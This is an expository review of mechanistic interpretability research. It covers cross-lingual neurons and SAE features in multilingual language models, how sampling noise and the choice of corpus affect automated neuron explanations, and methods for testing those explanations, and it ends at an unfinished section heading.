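Work from 2024 looked mainly for neurons that are active in one language but not in others, such as the French context neuron in Pythia. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) summarises this work as finding that these neurons lie mostly in the first and last layers and that related languages share many of them. About 25% of the neurons active on Japanese tasks were also active on Chinese ones, so switching off one language's neurons also affected the other.

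In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), switching off Chinese-selective neurons made a Chinese sentence much harder for the model to predict, but not an English one. This shows that the model uses those neurons for Chinese, but it doesn't show what they respond to within Chinese.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, selected the MLP neurons whose activations were most often above zero in each language, then counted how many of these neurons each pair of languages shared. Arabic shared more with Hebrew, a related language, than with Swahili. The shared neurons were mostly in the middle and final layers.

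The team concludes that these neurons carry shared semantic information, but the rule for selecting them doesn't test for it. The rule favours neurons that are active on a large share of all tokens, such as those that respond to punctuation or common grammatical words. A neuron that responded to earthquakes in every language would be active on very few tokens, so it would never be selected.

### Concept neurons in BLOOM

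The most direct evidence about meaning comes from Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*. They studied BLOOM, a family of open multilingual models with public snapshots from several stages of training. For the smaller model, with 560 million parameters, they chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake", "joy" and "house". For each sense, they used 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't, and machine-translated them all into the other languages.

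For each MLP neuron, they took the highest value in each sentence and asked how well it predicted whether the concept was present. Their expert score is the average precision. To calculate it, one ranks the sentences by the neuron's value and works down the list:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the share of the top $k$ sentences that contain the concept, and $R_k$ is the share of all sentences with the concept that are in the top $k$. If two of four sentences mention an earthquake and the neuron ranks them first and third, the score is $\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\approx 0.83$. A neuron unrelated to the concept scores roughly the share of sentences that contain it, which is between 0.09 and 0.5 in this dataset. Because the score uses the whole ranking, having ten sentences with the concept at the top isn't enough by itself for a high score.

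Each concept in each language then has a long list of scores, one per neuron. Riemenschneider and Frank compared the lists for two languages in two ways. They calculated the correlation across all neurons, and they counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring neurons were the same:

$$O=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2|}{500}$$

Both measures rose during training. The correlations were relatively weak at step 1,000 and much stronger by step 400,000, and most of the increase had happened by step 100,000. At the end of training, any two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons.

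That is far more than chance, since two random sets of 500 from the model's roughly 100,000 MLP neurons would share only two or three on average. But about five in six of the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish are not in the top 500 for another language. Some of these just miss the cutoff, since a neuron that ranks 480th in Spanish and 520th in Hindi counts as unshared. Others may hardly respond to the concept in the second language.

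Something other than the concept could also account for part of the overlap. Sentences about earthquakes tend to contain numbers and place names, and translation preserves both. A neuron that responds to numbers would then score higher for "earthquake" in every language. Riemenschneider and Frank don't report how much the top neurons for *different* concepts overlap between languages. That figure would show how much of the sixth is due to such effects.

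Writing system made a large difference. Languages in the Latin alphabet aligned broadly with each other and were strongly divided from the rest. Hindi and Marathi, which share a script, formed a small cluster, as did Assamese and Bengali. But Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which belong to one family, aligned closely despite using four different scripts. In a smaller model that the researchers trained themselves, Germanic and Romance languages aligned more with each other than with Bantu languages, although all of them use the Latin alphabet.

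*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found similar levels of overlap for neurons that encode social bias, a very different kind of concept. It covered four languages and three newer models. Any two languages shared between 6.6% and 30.6% of these neurons. Overlap was consistently low for pairs that included Filipino, the language with the least training data, and lowest for Chinese and Filipino.

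### What happens when the neurons are set by hand

Riemenschneider and Frank also tested how the neurons affect the model's output. They took the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish text, fixed each at its median value on sentences with that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. At training step 10,000, the model mostly wrote Spanish text related to the concept. At step 400,000, it mostly wrote English. With the Spanish "earthquake" neurons, for example, it wrote a report of strong earthquakes in Japan.

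The switch to English is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model without a prompt has to write in some language and English was the most common one in BLOOM's training data. The text staying on topic is better evidence, because it suggests that neurons found in Spanish influence what the model writes in English. The researchers measured the language of 100 outputs for each of the 200 concepts, but they support the claim about topic with examples, some of which match the concept only loosely. For example, the Chinese "earthquake" neurons led to a passage about there being no obvious risk to a city's infrastructure.

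The intervention also changed 500 neurons at once, so most of them might still respond to the concept only in Spanish.

### Into a shared space and back

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) offers an explanation for why meanings might be shared across languages in some layers but not in others. Earlier studies had suggested that multilingual models convert text from any language into a common, rather English-like form, process it in the middle layers, and convert the result into the output language. The hypothesis is that particular MLP neurons make these conversions. Type-1 neurons move the text's representation from its own language's region of the vector space towards the shared region, and type-2 neurons, in later layers, move it towards the output language's region.

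To find them, the researchers estimated the centre $C$ of the target region by averaging the vectors of many sentences. They then measured how much closer each neuron's contribution brings a sentence to that centre:

$$\text{Score}_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[\cos(r_k+a_{i,k}v_i,\;C)-\cos(r_k,\;C)\big]$$

In this formula, $r_k$ is the residual stream for sentence $k$ just before the MLP, $a_{i,k}$ is the neuron's value, and $v_i$ is the fixed vector the neuron writes. The cosine is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. The main model was Llama 3 8B. The languages were Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian, each paired with English.

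A sentence and its translation normally have much more similar vectors in the middle layers than two unrelated sentences do. When the team switched off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, most of that difference in similarity disappeared. Switching off 1,000 randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

Type-1 neurons were also less tied to a single language. The team measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a neuron's activation depends on whether the text is in a given language. For the top 100 neurons, the values were 0.02 to 0.16 for Type-1 and 0.19 to 0.40 for Type-2. Dutch and Italian shared about 860 of their top 1,000 Type-1 neurons and about 680 of their top 1,000 Type-2 neurons. Japanese and Dutch shared about 560 and 370, respectively.

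What does this predict about explanations? Suppose a sentence reaches some layer as the vector $h$ in English and as $h+d$ in Japanese, where $d$ is whatever difference remains between the languages. The input to an MLP unit with weights $w$ is then

$$w\cdot(h+d)=w\cdot h+w\cdot d$$

If the two languages have fully converged, $d$ is close to zero and every unit in the layer has nearly the same value for both. An explanation based on English text should then work in Japanese. If $d$ is large, only units whose weights happen to be insensitive to it will behave the same way. So the hypothesis predicts that meanings are most stable in the middle layers.

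In an intermediate case, a unit responds to the same property in both languages, but a shift in its threshold can change the explanation it receives. Suppose a unit's input is 3 for "freezing" and 1 for "chilly" in English, and $w\cdot d$ is −2 for Japanese. With ReLU, the Japanese values are 1 and 0. Someone who studied the unit only in Japanese might label it "extreme cold", although it tracks cold in both languages.

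Several results fit the prediction. In BLOOM's 24 layers, concept neurons overlapped most in layers 10 to 17. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, while features specific to one language were mostly in the middle to late layers. The studies agree that later layers are more language-specific, but they disagree about the earliest layers, where we would expect many language-specific units under the transfer account.

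Tezuka and Inoue found that Japanese and Korean sentences did not fully join the shared region even in the middle layers, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), which groups a model's activations into concepts instead of looking at neurons, reports that sharing between English and Mandarin depends heavily on how the model was trained. An explanation that carries over from English to Dutch may therefore fail in Korean, and whether it carries over at all may depend on the model.

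One of the team's own results fits the hypothesis poorly. They switched off the top 1,000 Type-1 neurons and tested the model on factual questions it had previously answered reasonably well, with an average score of about 0.65. The score fell by 0.49 in Italian and 0.41 in Dutch, but by only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. If these neurons mattered because they map foreign text into an English-like space, one would expect the largest losses in the languages that start furthest from English, but those languages lost the least. Perhaps the Italian and Dutch neurons serve general functions that the model also uses for English.

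### Do shared contributions go with consistent answers?

A model may complete "Paris is the capital of" correctly but fail when the city's name is in Tamil. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) used such changes to study the link between neurons and answers. They replaced the subject of English factual statements with its name in another language and compared the model's predictions for the two versions. They also estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the correct answer.

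The neurons' contributions were almost the same in the English and Indonesian versions and differed slightly between the English and Tamil versions. Across five models, the correlation between these patterns and the consistency of the predictions ranged from 0.40 to 0.71. Ai and colleagues interpret this as a link between shared neurons and consistent answers. However, they describe the neuron measure as a difference in contributions, which should make the correlation negative, so they presumably reversed the scale.

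To test whether neurons contribute to inconsistent answers, the team copied neuron values from the all-English version into the mixed one, in four or five layers per model. This made predictions more consistent in the larger encoder and encoder-decoder models but not in the smaller ones. The Llama models showed the opposite pattern, with consistency improving in the 1-billion-parameter model but not in the 8-billion-parameter one. So neurons can contribute to inconsistent answers in some models.

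This evidence shows how neurons affect the answer, but not what they respond to. Two neurons could contribute equally to the answer "France" even if one responds to Paris and the other to any question about a country. The mixed sentences are also mostly English, so they provide little evidence about how a neuron behaves in a whole paragraph of Tamil.

### Descriptions that name the wrong language

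A neuron can work in several languages even when its description mentions only one or two. The best examples come from an appendix by Arora and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, 54 prompts in all. They then looked for units whose contribution to the output singled out one word, or one property such as size, in all nine languages.

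They used AUROC, the chance that a unit contributes more on a random prompt about the target than on a random prompt about something else. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the unit's contribution perfectly separates the two kinds of prompt. The descriptions came from an earlier project, in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each unit and the researchers kept the one that best predicted the unit's activations.

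| Layer (0–31) | What the description mentions | Target | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | German "kalter" and "kaltes", Spanish "fria", in cold conditions | Cold | 0.943 |
| 2 | Fragments such as "calent" and "calore" | Hot | 1.000 |
| 25 | Italian "più" ("more") | Size | 0.889 |
| 25 | Spanish "más" and Italian "più" | Slow | 1.000 |
| 26 | Two short words in Cyrillic | Fast | 1.000 |

A score of 1 means that the unit contributed more on each of the nine "slow" prompts than on any of the other 45. A unit for "más" would be unsurprising if those nine prompts were all in Spanish, but they include Chinese, Arabic and Hindi ones. A unit with random contributions would score 1 about once in 5 billion tries, so the team could not have found this one by chance just by searching through many units.

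The lower scores also imply that the units serve many languages. If a unit contributes on $k$ of the $n$ target prompts and on none of the others, its score is

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{k}{2n}$$

For "cold", $n$ is 9, and the formula gives almost exactly 0.943 for eight prompts, so the "kalter" unit probably contributes in eight of the nine languages. There are 18 prompts about size, and 0.889 corresponds to 14 of them. Each language has two prompts, so a unit that the description ties to Italian would contribute in at least seven languages.

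The descriptions may still be accurate for the text they were based on. Spanish and Italian form comparatives by putting a separate word before the adjective, as in "más rápido", while English often changes the ending, as in "faster". A unit that helps the model express "faster" in any language might have its clearest examples on "más" and "più". Someone searching for an English unit for speed would then pass over it because of its description.

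These scores measure how much a unit contributes to an answer, not how strongly it activates, so they mix what the unit represents with its effect on the answer. The evidence for the "slow" unit covers only its contrast with five other adjectives in one kind of question, and nobody checked what the unit does in ordinary text. The table also complicates the picture of the layers, because some units in layers 25 and 26, late in a 32-layer model, single out the same word in all nine languages.

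Andrylie and colleagues report the reverse case. Two of their SAE features are active mainly in English, but neither feature's automatic description mentions English. One describes conversational fragments and filler words, and the other describes dates, names and conjunctions in formal writing. The omission makes sense if nearly all the examples were in English, because the language would then look like background rather than something the examples share.

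Across all the languages studied, explanations averaged 0.85 in precision but only 0.64 in recall, so they missed about a third of the cases in which features were active.

### Has anyone tested an English explanation in another language?

No one appears to have published a test that explains a neuron from English text and then scores the explanation on other languages. The closest study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), examines SAE features and describes the question as previously untested.

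Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert between them without loss. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. He selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content. If a label such as "violent content" holds generally, the feature should also be active on the Serbian version.

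Features often failed to activate on the Serbian sentences, missing them up to four times as often as they missed an English rewording. They also missed Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as Latin Serbian, although the words were identical. The gap between languages grew in later layers, which fits the pattern for neurons.

Karne notes that the factor of four is an upper bound, because he selected the features for being active on English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The test also covered only the last token of each sentence. A feature for storms could activate on the word "storm" in the middle of a Serbian sentence and be inactive by the end, which would count as a miss.

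The study is also better evidence about the features than about their labels. When Karne added back the features whose labels described form or language instead of content, the miss rates barely changed. So features were less reliably active on Serbian, whatever their labels described. Someone who relied on a content label to monitor Serbian text would still miss cases. A better-worded label could warn them that the feature is less reliable in Serbian, but it would not make the feature respond to those cases.

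## How much of an apparent change of meaning is sampling noise?

A neuron's explanation can change with the size of the sample, even if the corpus stays the same. In 10 billion tokens of the Pile, 16 of the top 20 passages for the Pythia-70M neuron L1.N111 contain "Schönhe" words. In 300 million tokens, Gurnee and colleagues found that the same neuron looked like a detector of assorted word pairs, such as "International Coven".

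Both samples came from the same corpus. If they had come from different corpora, a researcher would probably have concluded that the neuron means something different in each.

A change between corpora means little until someone compares it with the change between two samples of one corpus, preferably of equal size. The BERT study lacks this baseline, and its corpora differed in size, so the top ten sentences were the highest 0.017% of the smallest corpus but the highest 0.005% of the largest.

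### Larger samples favour rarer text

Suppose the 16 "Schönhe" passages were the only ones of their kind in the 10 billion tokens. A random sample of 300 million tokens would contain 0.48 of them on average, and would contain none with probability $e^{-0.48}$, or about 62%. So even with a sample that large, a researcher could easily miss what activates this neuron most.

The larger sample didn't produce a better explanation, though, since the German label covers less of what activates the neuron. Searching more text makes the top of the list easier to reproduce, but it also makes rare text more likely to appear there.

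*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which shrinks with more data, from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim, which more data doesn't reduce. For L1.N111, the top 20 passages show what activates the neuron most strongly, while an explanation is meant to describe what activates it in general.

Stored examples can also miss fairly common text. In *From Input to Output* (2026), 45 stored examples for one SAE feature mostly showed it active on the English word "the". Testing single tokens directly gave high values for "InThe", the Italian "nel", "nella" and "nei", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. None of the 22 tokens that activated the feature in the first test appeared in the stored examples.

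The two findings may be compatible, because "nel" means "in the". If the feature responds to that phrase in any language, it would be active on "the" in English text, and a reader could easily overlook the "in" before it.

### Measuring the noise

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on sampling noise. The study covered SAE features, not neurons, in Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model. It used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from each of four corpora: the Pile, Wikipedia, GitHub code and C4, a collection of cleaned web pages. Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation for each feature from the ten sequences that activated it most, then scored the explanation.

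They used four scores, and the two most relevant here are simulation and detection. In detection, the model sorts ten activating and ten random sequences by whether they fit the explanation. A detection score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

In one experiment the team changed the corpus. In another they kept a single sample of the Pile and made five random draws of ten sequences from each feature's top 100. Each draw got its own explanation and score. Two draws share only one sequence on average, so they are nearly separate sets of evidence about the same feature. However, all five draws come from the same sample of the corpus, and they include weaker activations than the top ten sequences do.

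To measure reliability, the team used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

Here is an invented example with three features. The second sample has two versions, and the features keep their scores in only one of them.

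| Feature | First sample | Second sample, stable | Second sample, unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With two samples, a standard estimate of the ICC is $(B-W)/(B+W)$, where $B$ is twice the variance of the features' average scores and $W$ is the average variance within a feature. In the stable version, $B$ is 0.285 and $W$ is 0.003, for an ICC of 0.98. In the unstable version, they are 0.105 and 0.123, for an ICC of −0.08. The estimate is negative when scores vary more within features than between them, even though a true share of variance can't be. The average score is 0.5 throughout, so comparing only averages would show no difference between the two versions.

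The real values were as follows. The team treats anything below 0.5 as poor.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus | 0.028 | 0.155 | 0.151 | 0.414 |
| The ten sequences, same corpus | −0.021 | −0.049 | 0.178 | 0.071 |
| The model writing the explanation | 0.568 | 0.435 | 0.747 | 0.846 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.860 | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.926 |

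The scores were just as unreliable across different sets of sequences from the same corpus (second row) as across corpora (first row). The first row alone is therefore not enough to conclude that most features mean something different in each corpus.

Average scores show little of this variation. Pythia's average simulation score was 0.705 on the Pile, 0.674 on C4, 0.663 on Wikipedia and 0.567 on code. Its average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688.

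Scores were unreliable even between the Pile and C4. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, since both are general web text. That is plausible, but the Pile also contains patents, legal text and medical abstracts, so it differs from C4 more than that description suggests. Comparing two samples of the Pile would have been cleaner, but the study doesn't do this.

The team also reports that the ten features with the highest simulation scores on one corpus were no more likely than chance to rank in the top ten on another. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of ten from the 190 features active in all four corpora would share only about half a feature on average.

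### Why the scores are so noisy

Much of the noise probably comes from scoring each explanation on very little text. With ten activating and ten random sequences, a single changed answer moves the detection score by 0.05. In the experiment with repeated draws, the standard deviation between features was also about 0.05, so one answer can move a feature from average to about one standard deviation above average.

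Simulation has a similar problem. The paper describes the simulation score in the usual way, as a correlation over many tokens, but the instructions in its printed prompt are to give one number per passage. Each score may therefore rest on as few as ten pairs of numbers. If the true correlation is 0.5, 95% of ten-pair samples will give a correlation between about −0.19 and 0.86.

All five draws for feature 2208 in Pythia produced nearly identical explanations, which concerned algebraic equations and variable assignments. The feature's simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729 even though its apparent meaning did not change. Its detection score was 0.650 every time.

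Some of the variation doesn't look like chance. Pythia's average simulation scores in the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, and those of Apertus were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. If the draws were independent, averages over this many features should vary by only about 0.02, and the two models' averages should not rise and fall together. Perhaps each draw used the same random choice for every feature, and so took sequences of the same ranks in the same order.

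Whatever the cause, part of the apparent noise is a shift shared by all features. A rough correction using the published averages and standard deviations raises the ICC for repeated draws to about 0.12 in Pythia and 0.04 in Apertus, so the simulation scores are still very unreliable.

The corpus samples are also tiny, at 320,000 tokens each, about a thousandth of the smaller sample for L1.N111. Suppose a feature responds to something that occurs once in a million tokens in every corpus. A sample of this size has a 27% chance of containing it, so the chance that exactly one of two samples contains it is 40%. The feature would then seem to have a meaning in one corpus that it lacks in the other. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on the Pile sample, 115 had fewer than ten activating sequences to explain.

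The samples may also not represent their corpora. The team cut texts to 32 tokens, so many sequences are probably the openings of documents, which would explain why several of the printed explanations mention headings, abstracts or introductory sentences. Three of the four explanations printed for code mention assembly, a low-level programming language, which suggests that the sample contained an unusual amount of it. A feature whose meaning seems to change in the code sample might behave differently in the middle of a Python file.

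### How much is left for the corpus?

The low ICC for repeated draws doesn't mean that the corpus has no effect. The team also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores:

| Source of variation | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38% | 39% | 60% | 46% |
| Draw of sequences | 50% | 47% | 20% | 17% |

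Changing the corpus also changes the sequences, so the effect attributed to the corpus includes some sampling noise. If that noise is as large as the noise between draws, it could account for all of the corpus's effect on simulation scores but only about a third of its effect on detection scores. These figures are rough because the experiments only partly overlap, and drawing from the top 100 instead of taking the top ten may exaggerate the noise.

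The wording of the explanations is more relevant to meaning than their scores are. The team measured the similarity between explanations of the same feature, where 1 means identical. In Pythia, similarity averaged 0.892 when the explanations came from different draws of one corpus and 0.840 when they came from different corpora. In Apertus, the averages were 0.878 and 0.824. Explanations did change more when the corpus changed, but about two-thirds of the gap between the cross-corpus average and 1 was also present within a single corpus.

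The two-thirds figure could overstate the role of noise, since this kind of similarity measure often gives high values to unrelated text. For one Apertus feature, the explanations from different corpora shared no obvious concept, yet their similarity averaged 0.814. If unrelated explanations typically score around 0.8, the average Apertus feature's explanations were almost unrelated across corpora and noticeably more similar within the Pile. The similarity between explanations of different features would settle this, but the study doesn't report it.

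When GPT-4o mini wrote the explanation from the same ten sequences instead of Gemini Flash, similarity in Pythia fell to 0.853, nearly as low as when the corpus changed. Some of the difference between two explanations therefore comes from the choice of explainer, as it did with the human annotators of BERT.

### Two features that seemed to change meaning

Two Pythia features show why it is hard to interpret individual cases:

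| Corpus | Feature 3070 | Simulation | Feature 7223 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Products, services or technical processes | 0.813 | Bacterial species, often in infections | 0.874 |
| C4 | Promotional text about businesses and products | 0.741 | Diseases, viruses and bacteria | 0.881 |
| Wikipedia | Disclosures, revelations or directives | 0.444 | Diseases and medical conditions | 0.694 |
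| Code | Comments in assembly language | 0.743 | Computer viruses | 0.793 |

The labels for feature 7223 were probably too narrow. Pathogens and computer viruses both involve infection, and one would expect pathogens to appear in medical text and computer viruses in code. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude the same, partly because the simulation scores are similar. But they scored each explanation on its own corpus, so similar scores show only that each label fits its own examples. The scores for one Apertus feature were just as steady, even though its labels were as different as "headings" and "assembly language code".

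A more informative test would check whether the feature is active on a news article that describes a computer worm without using the words "virus" or "infection". If it isn't, the feature may respond to particular words instead of the general idea.

Feature 3070 is a better candidate for a real change of meaning, because no obvious label covers product descriptions, disclosures and comments in code. Its lower score on Wikipedia adds little evidence, since feature 2208's score changed by more than twice as much with the same explanation. Encyclopedias also contain little promotional text, so the ten Wikipedia sequences may have activated the feature only weakly.

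If a second sample of Wikipedia produced a third label, "disclosures" would probably be an accident of the first ten sequences. If it produced "disclosures" again, the next step would be to measure the feature's activation on Wikipedia articles about products. High activation would suggest that the feature responds to both disclosures and product descriptions, while low activation would suggest that "product descriptions" was too broad a label.

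### Good explanations of untrained networks

A larger sample would reduce the noise, but it wouldn't show that a stable explanation describes something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this by replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers with the same mean and variance. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomised models and had a language model explain 100 features from each autoencoder.

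The main score was "fuzzing", which measures how well a language model can use an explanation to judge whether the right tokens in a passage are marked. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, though the trained versions had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance when the trained model received random noise in place of each token, so the score does at least differ between text and noise.

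Fuzzing was one of the least reliable scores in the study of Pythia and Apertus. Rewording an explanation lowered its ICC to 0.24 in Pythia. But averages over 100 features are less sensitive to such noise, and detection gave similar results.

The randomised and trained models had similar scores but different features. In randomised models, features tended to respond to one token or a few. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties.

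A feature that responds to one word will do so wherever the word appears. An explanation that names the word would therefore hold in every corpus, even if the network had learned nothing, but an explanation based on the surrounding text could change. For example, a feature that tracked the token "virus" in an untrained network might get the label "diseases" from medical articles and "malware" from code.

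In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model, fixing either its feature directions or their activation patterns at random values. The interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Random directions also did well in BERT.

### Do these results apply to neurons?

The point about rare text applies to neurons as much as to SAE features, and L1.N111 is itself a neuron. Scoring an explanation on 10 or 20 passages is a problem for any kind of unit.

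The ICC values were measured on autoencoder features and may not apply to MLP neurons. The Pythia autoencoder allows about 160 of its 16,384 features (1%) to be active on each token, and many features were active too rarely to supply ten sequences. MLP neurons are typically active more often, which should reduce sampling noise. But they are also more often polysemantic, so two draws from a neuron's top 100 passages could easily show different concepts. It is unclear which effect would be larger. The result on randomised networks also concerns autoencoders, and applying it to MLP neurons would require a similar test on them.

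*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* does examine neurons, though in image models. It gives a limit on how far a measured score can be from its true value. For AUROC, a concept present in a fraction $\rho$ of $n$ examples, and 95% confidence, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

With 10,000 examples, the worst-case limit on the error is 0.045 for a concept found in one example in ten, but 0.43 for one found in one example in a thousand. An error of 0.43 is most of the distance between chance and a perfect score, so the guarantee is almost useless for the rarer concept. Typical errors are smaller than these limits.

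The team also tested how stable the labels are by resampling their images 100 times with replacement and relabelling neurons in the image model ResNet-50 each time. The labelling method NetDissect gave more consistent labels than another method, CLIP-Dissect, so the noise depends on the method as well as the neuron.

The same resampling would work for text without new data. It would show whether an explanation depends on a few passages, since any given passage is missing from about 37% of resamples. But it can't add text that the original sample lacks. If the sample contains no word beginning with "Schönhe", none of the 100 resamples will either.

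## How can an explanation be tested and written to hold across corpora?

### Search several corpora separately

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to look at a neuron's top examples in more than one corpus. This catches the failure they found in BERT if researchers keep a separate list for each corpus, because the strongest pattern can take up every place in a merged list.

Large labelling projects tend to merge corpora. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research group Transluce, describes all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using a pool of one million chatbot conversations (LMSYS) and 10 billion tokens of web text (FineWeb). On a sample of 100 neurons, the best of 25 descriptions written by a language model had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions by a human expert.

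Pooling widened the range of text. The top excerpts for one last-layer neuron included English, Russian and Italian, and the winning description listed fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and the Cyrillic "НАБ". But the scores cover chat and web text together, so a description could work well on one and badly on the other without anyone noticing.

### Sample from the model's own training text

A researcher who isn't sure which corpora to choose can sample from the model's training text. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) did this in *GLUScope* for OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, unlike that of most open models. They drew 45,734 texts at random, just over 20 million tokens, and kept lists of the 16 texts with the most extreme values.

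Rare kinds of text can still be missing from the sample. If one training document in 100,000 is a patent, a sample of this size has a 63% chance of containing no patents at all. A larger sample would fix that, but a short list of top examples could still leave patents out. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to one pattern in web pages and another in patents, and patents supply 1% of the texts that activate it. The chance that all 16 top examples are web pages is $0.99^{16}$, or about 85%, however large the sample is.

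Researchers can draw a fixed amount of each kind of text and rank the examples within each kind separately, but this only works for kinds they thought to separate. The training text may also lack whole categories. OLMo's is almost entirely English and code, so a sample of it provides very little evidence about how a neuron behaves in Korean.

### Write text that should break the explanation

Someone testing the explanation "days of the week" can write sentences with and without "on" before the day, instead of relying on finding them in existing text. *SAGE* (2025) automates this kind of test for SAE features. One language model proposes explanations from highly activating text, and another writes passages to test them. A third examines the feature's activations on those passages, and a fourth decides whether to accept, reject or refine each explanation.

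Writing test inputs from an explanation is a good way to find out whether it is too broad, because the writer looks for cases where it fails. It is much worse at showing that an explanation is too narrow. Someone testing "punishments" would probably write about fines and red cards, but would have no reason to try "Reduce the sauce by half", even if the neuron also responds to it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated inputs favour overly specific explanations, and they advise against relying on them alone.

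Starting from real passages that activate the neuron avoids some of this. A researcher can change one thing at a time, such as the topic, the tense or the format, and see which change turns the neuron off.

### Write several explanations for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its description should list them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, automated this using FineWeb and LMSYS chats, the same two sources that Transluce pooled:

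1. GPT-4o reads the top excerpts and writes broad descriptions that include every plausible pattern.
2. GPT-4o splits these into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when".
3. A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one to represent each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each representative up to five times, guided by how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations on held-out text.

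The team tested four layers in each of three models. These are the ranges across layers:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score without rewriting | Score with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting improved the score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. However, both versions use several descriptions per neuron, so these figures don't show that several descriptions are better than one. The team chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may not be typical. They also reported no separate scores for web text and chat.

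The number of descriptions is not a reliable count of concepts either, because the procedure can split one concept in two and lose another. For one Llama neuron, the first raw description was about words such as "calculate" and "compute". The final list has six descriptions, all about programming symbols, comments and faulty or unfinished code. At least two concern the "#" that starts a comment, and none is about calculation.

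Part of the problem may be that NeuronScope groups descriptions, not passages, so it can't recover a pattern that GPT-4o overlooked in the first step. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) instead takes 1,000 passages spread across the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. PRISM's descriptions of one GPT-2 XL neuron include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had marked that neuron as possibly having a single meaning.

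When a neuron has several descriptions, one is more likely to score well by luck. PRISM's best description per neuron had an average AUROC of 0.85 in GPT-2 XL. When neurons were given descriptions written for other neurons, the best one still averaged 0.65, well above the chance level of 0.5 for a single description. Averaged over all five descriptions, the scores were 0.65 for the real ones and 0.52 for the reassigned ones. A method that writes several descriptions per neuron therefore needs a control with the same number of descriptions.

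PRISM used only English web text in these tests. Running it separately on each corpus would combine two of the remedies and show whether a group found in one corpus reappears in another.

### Record more than the highest values

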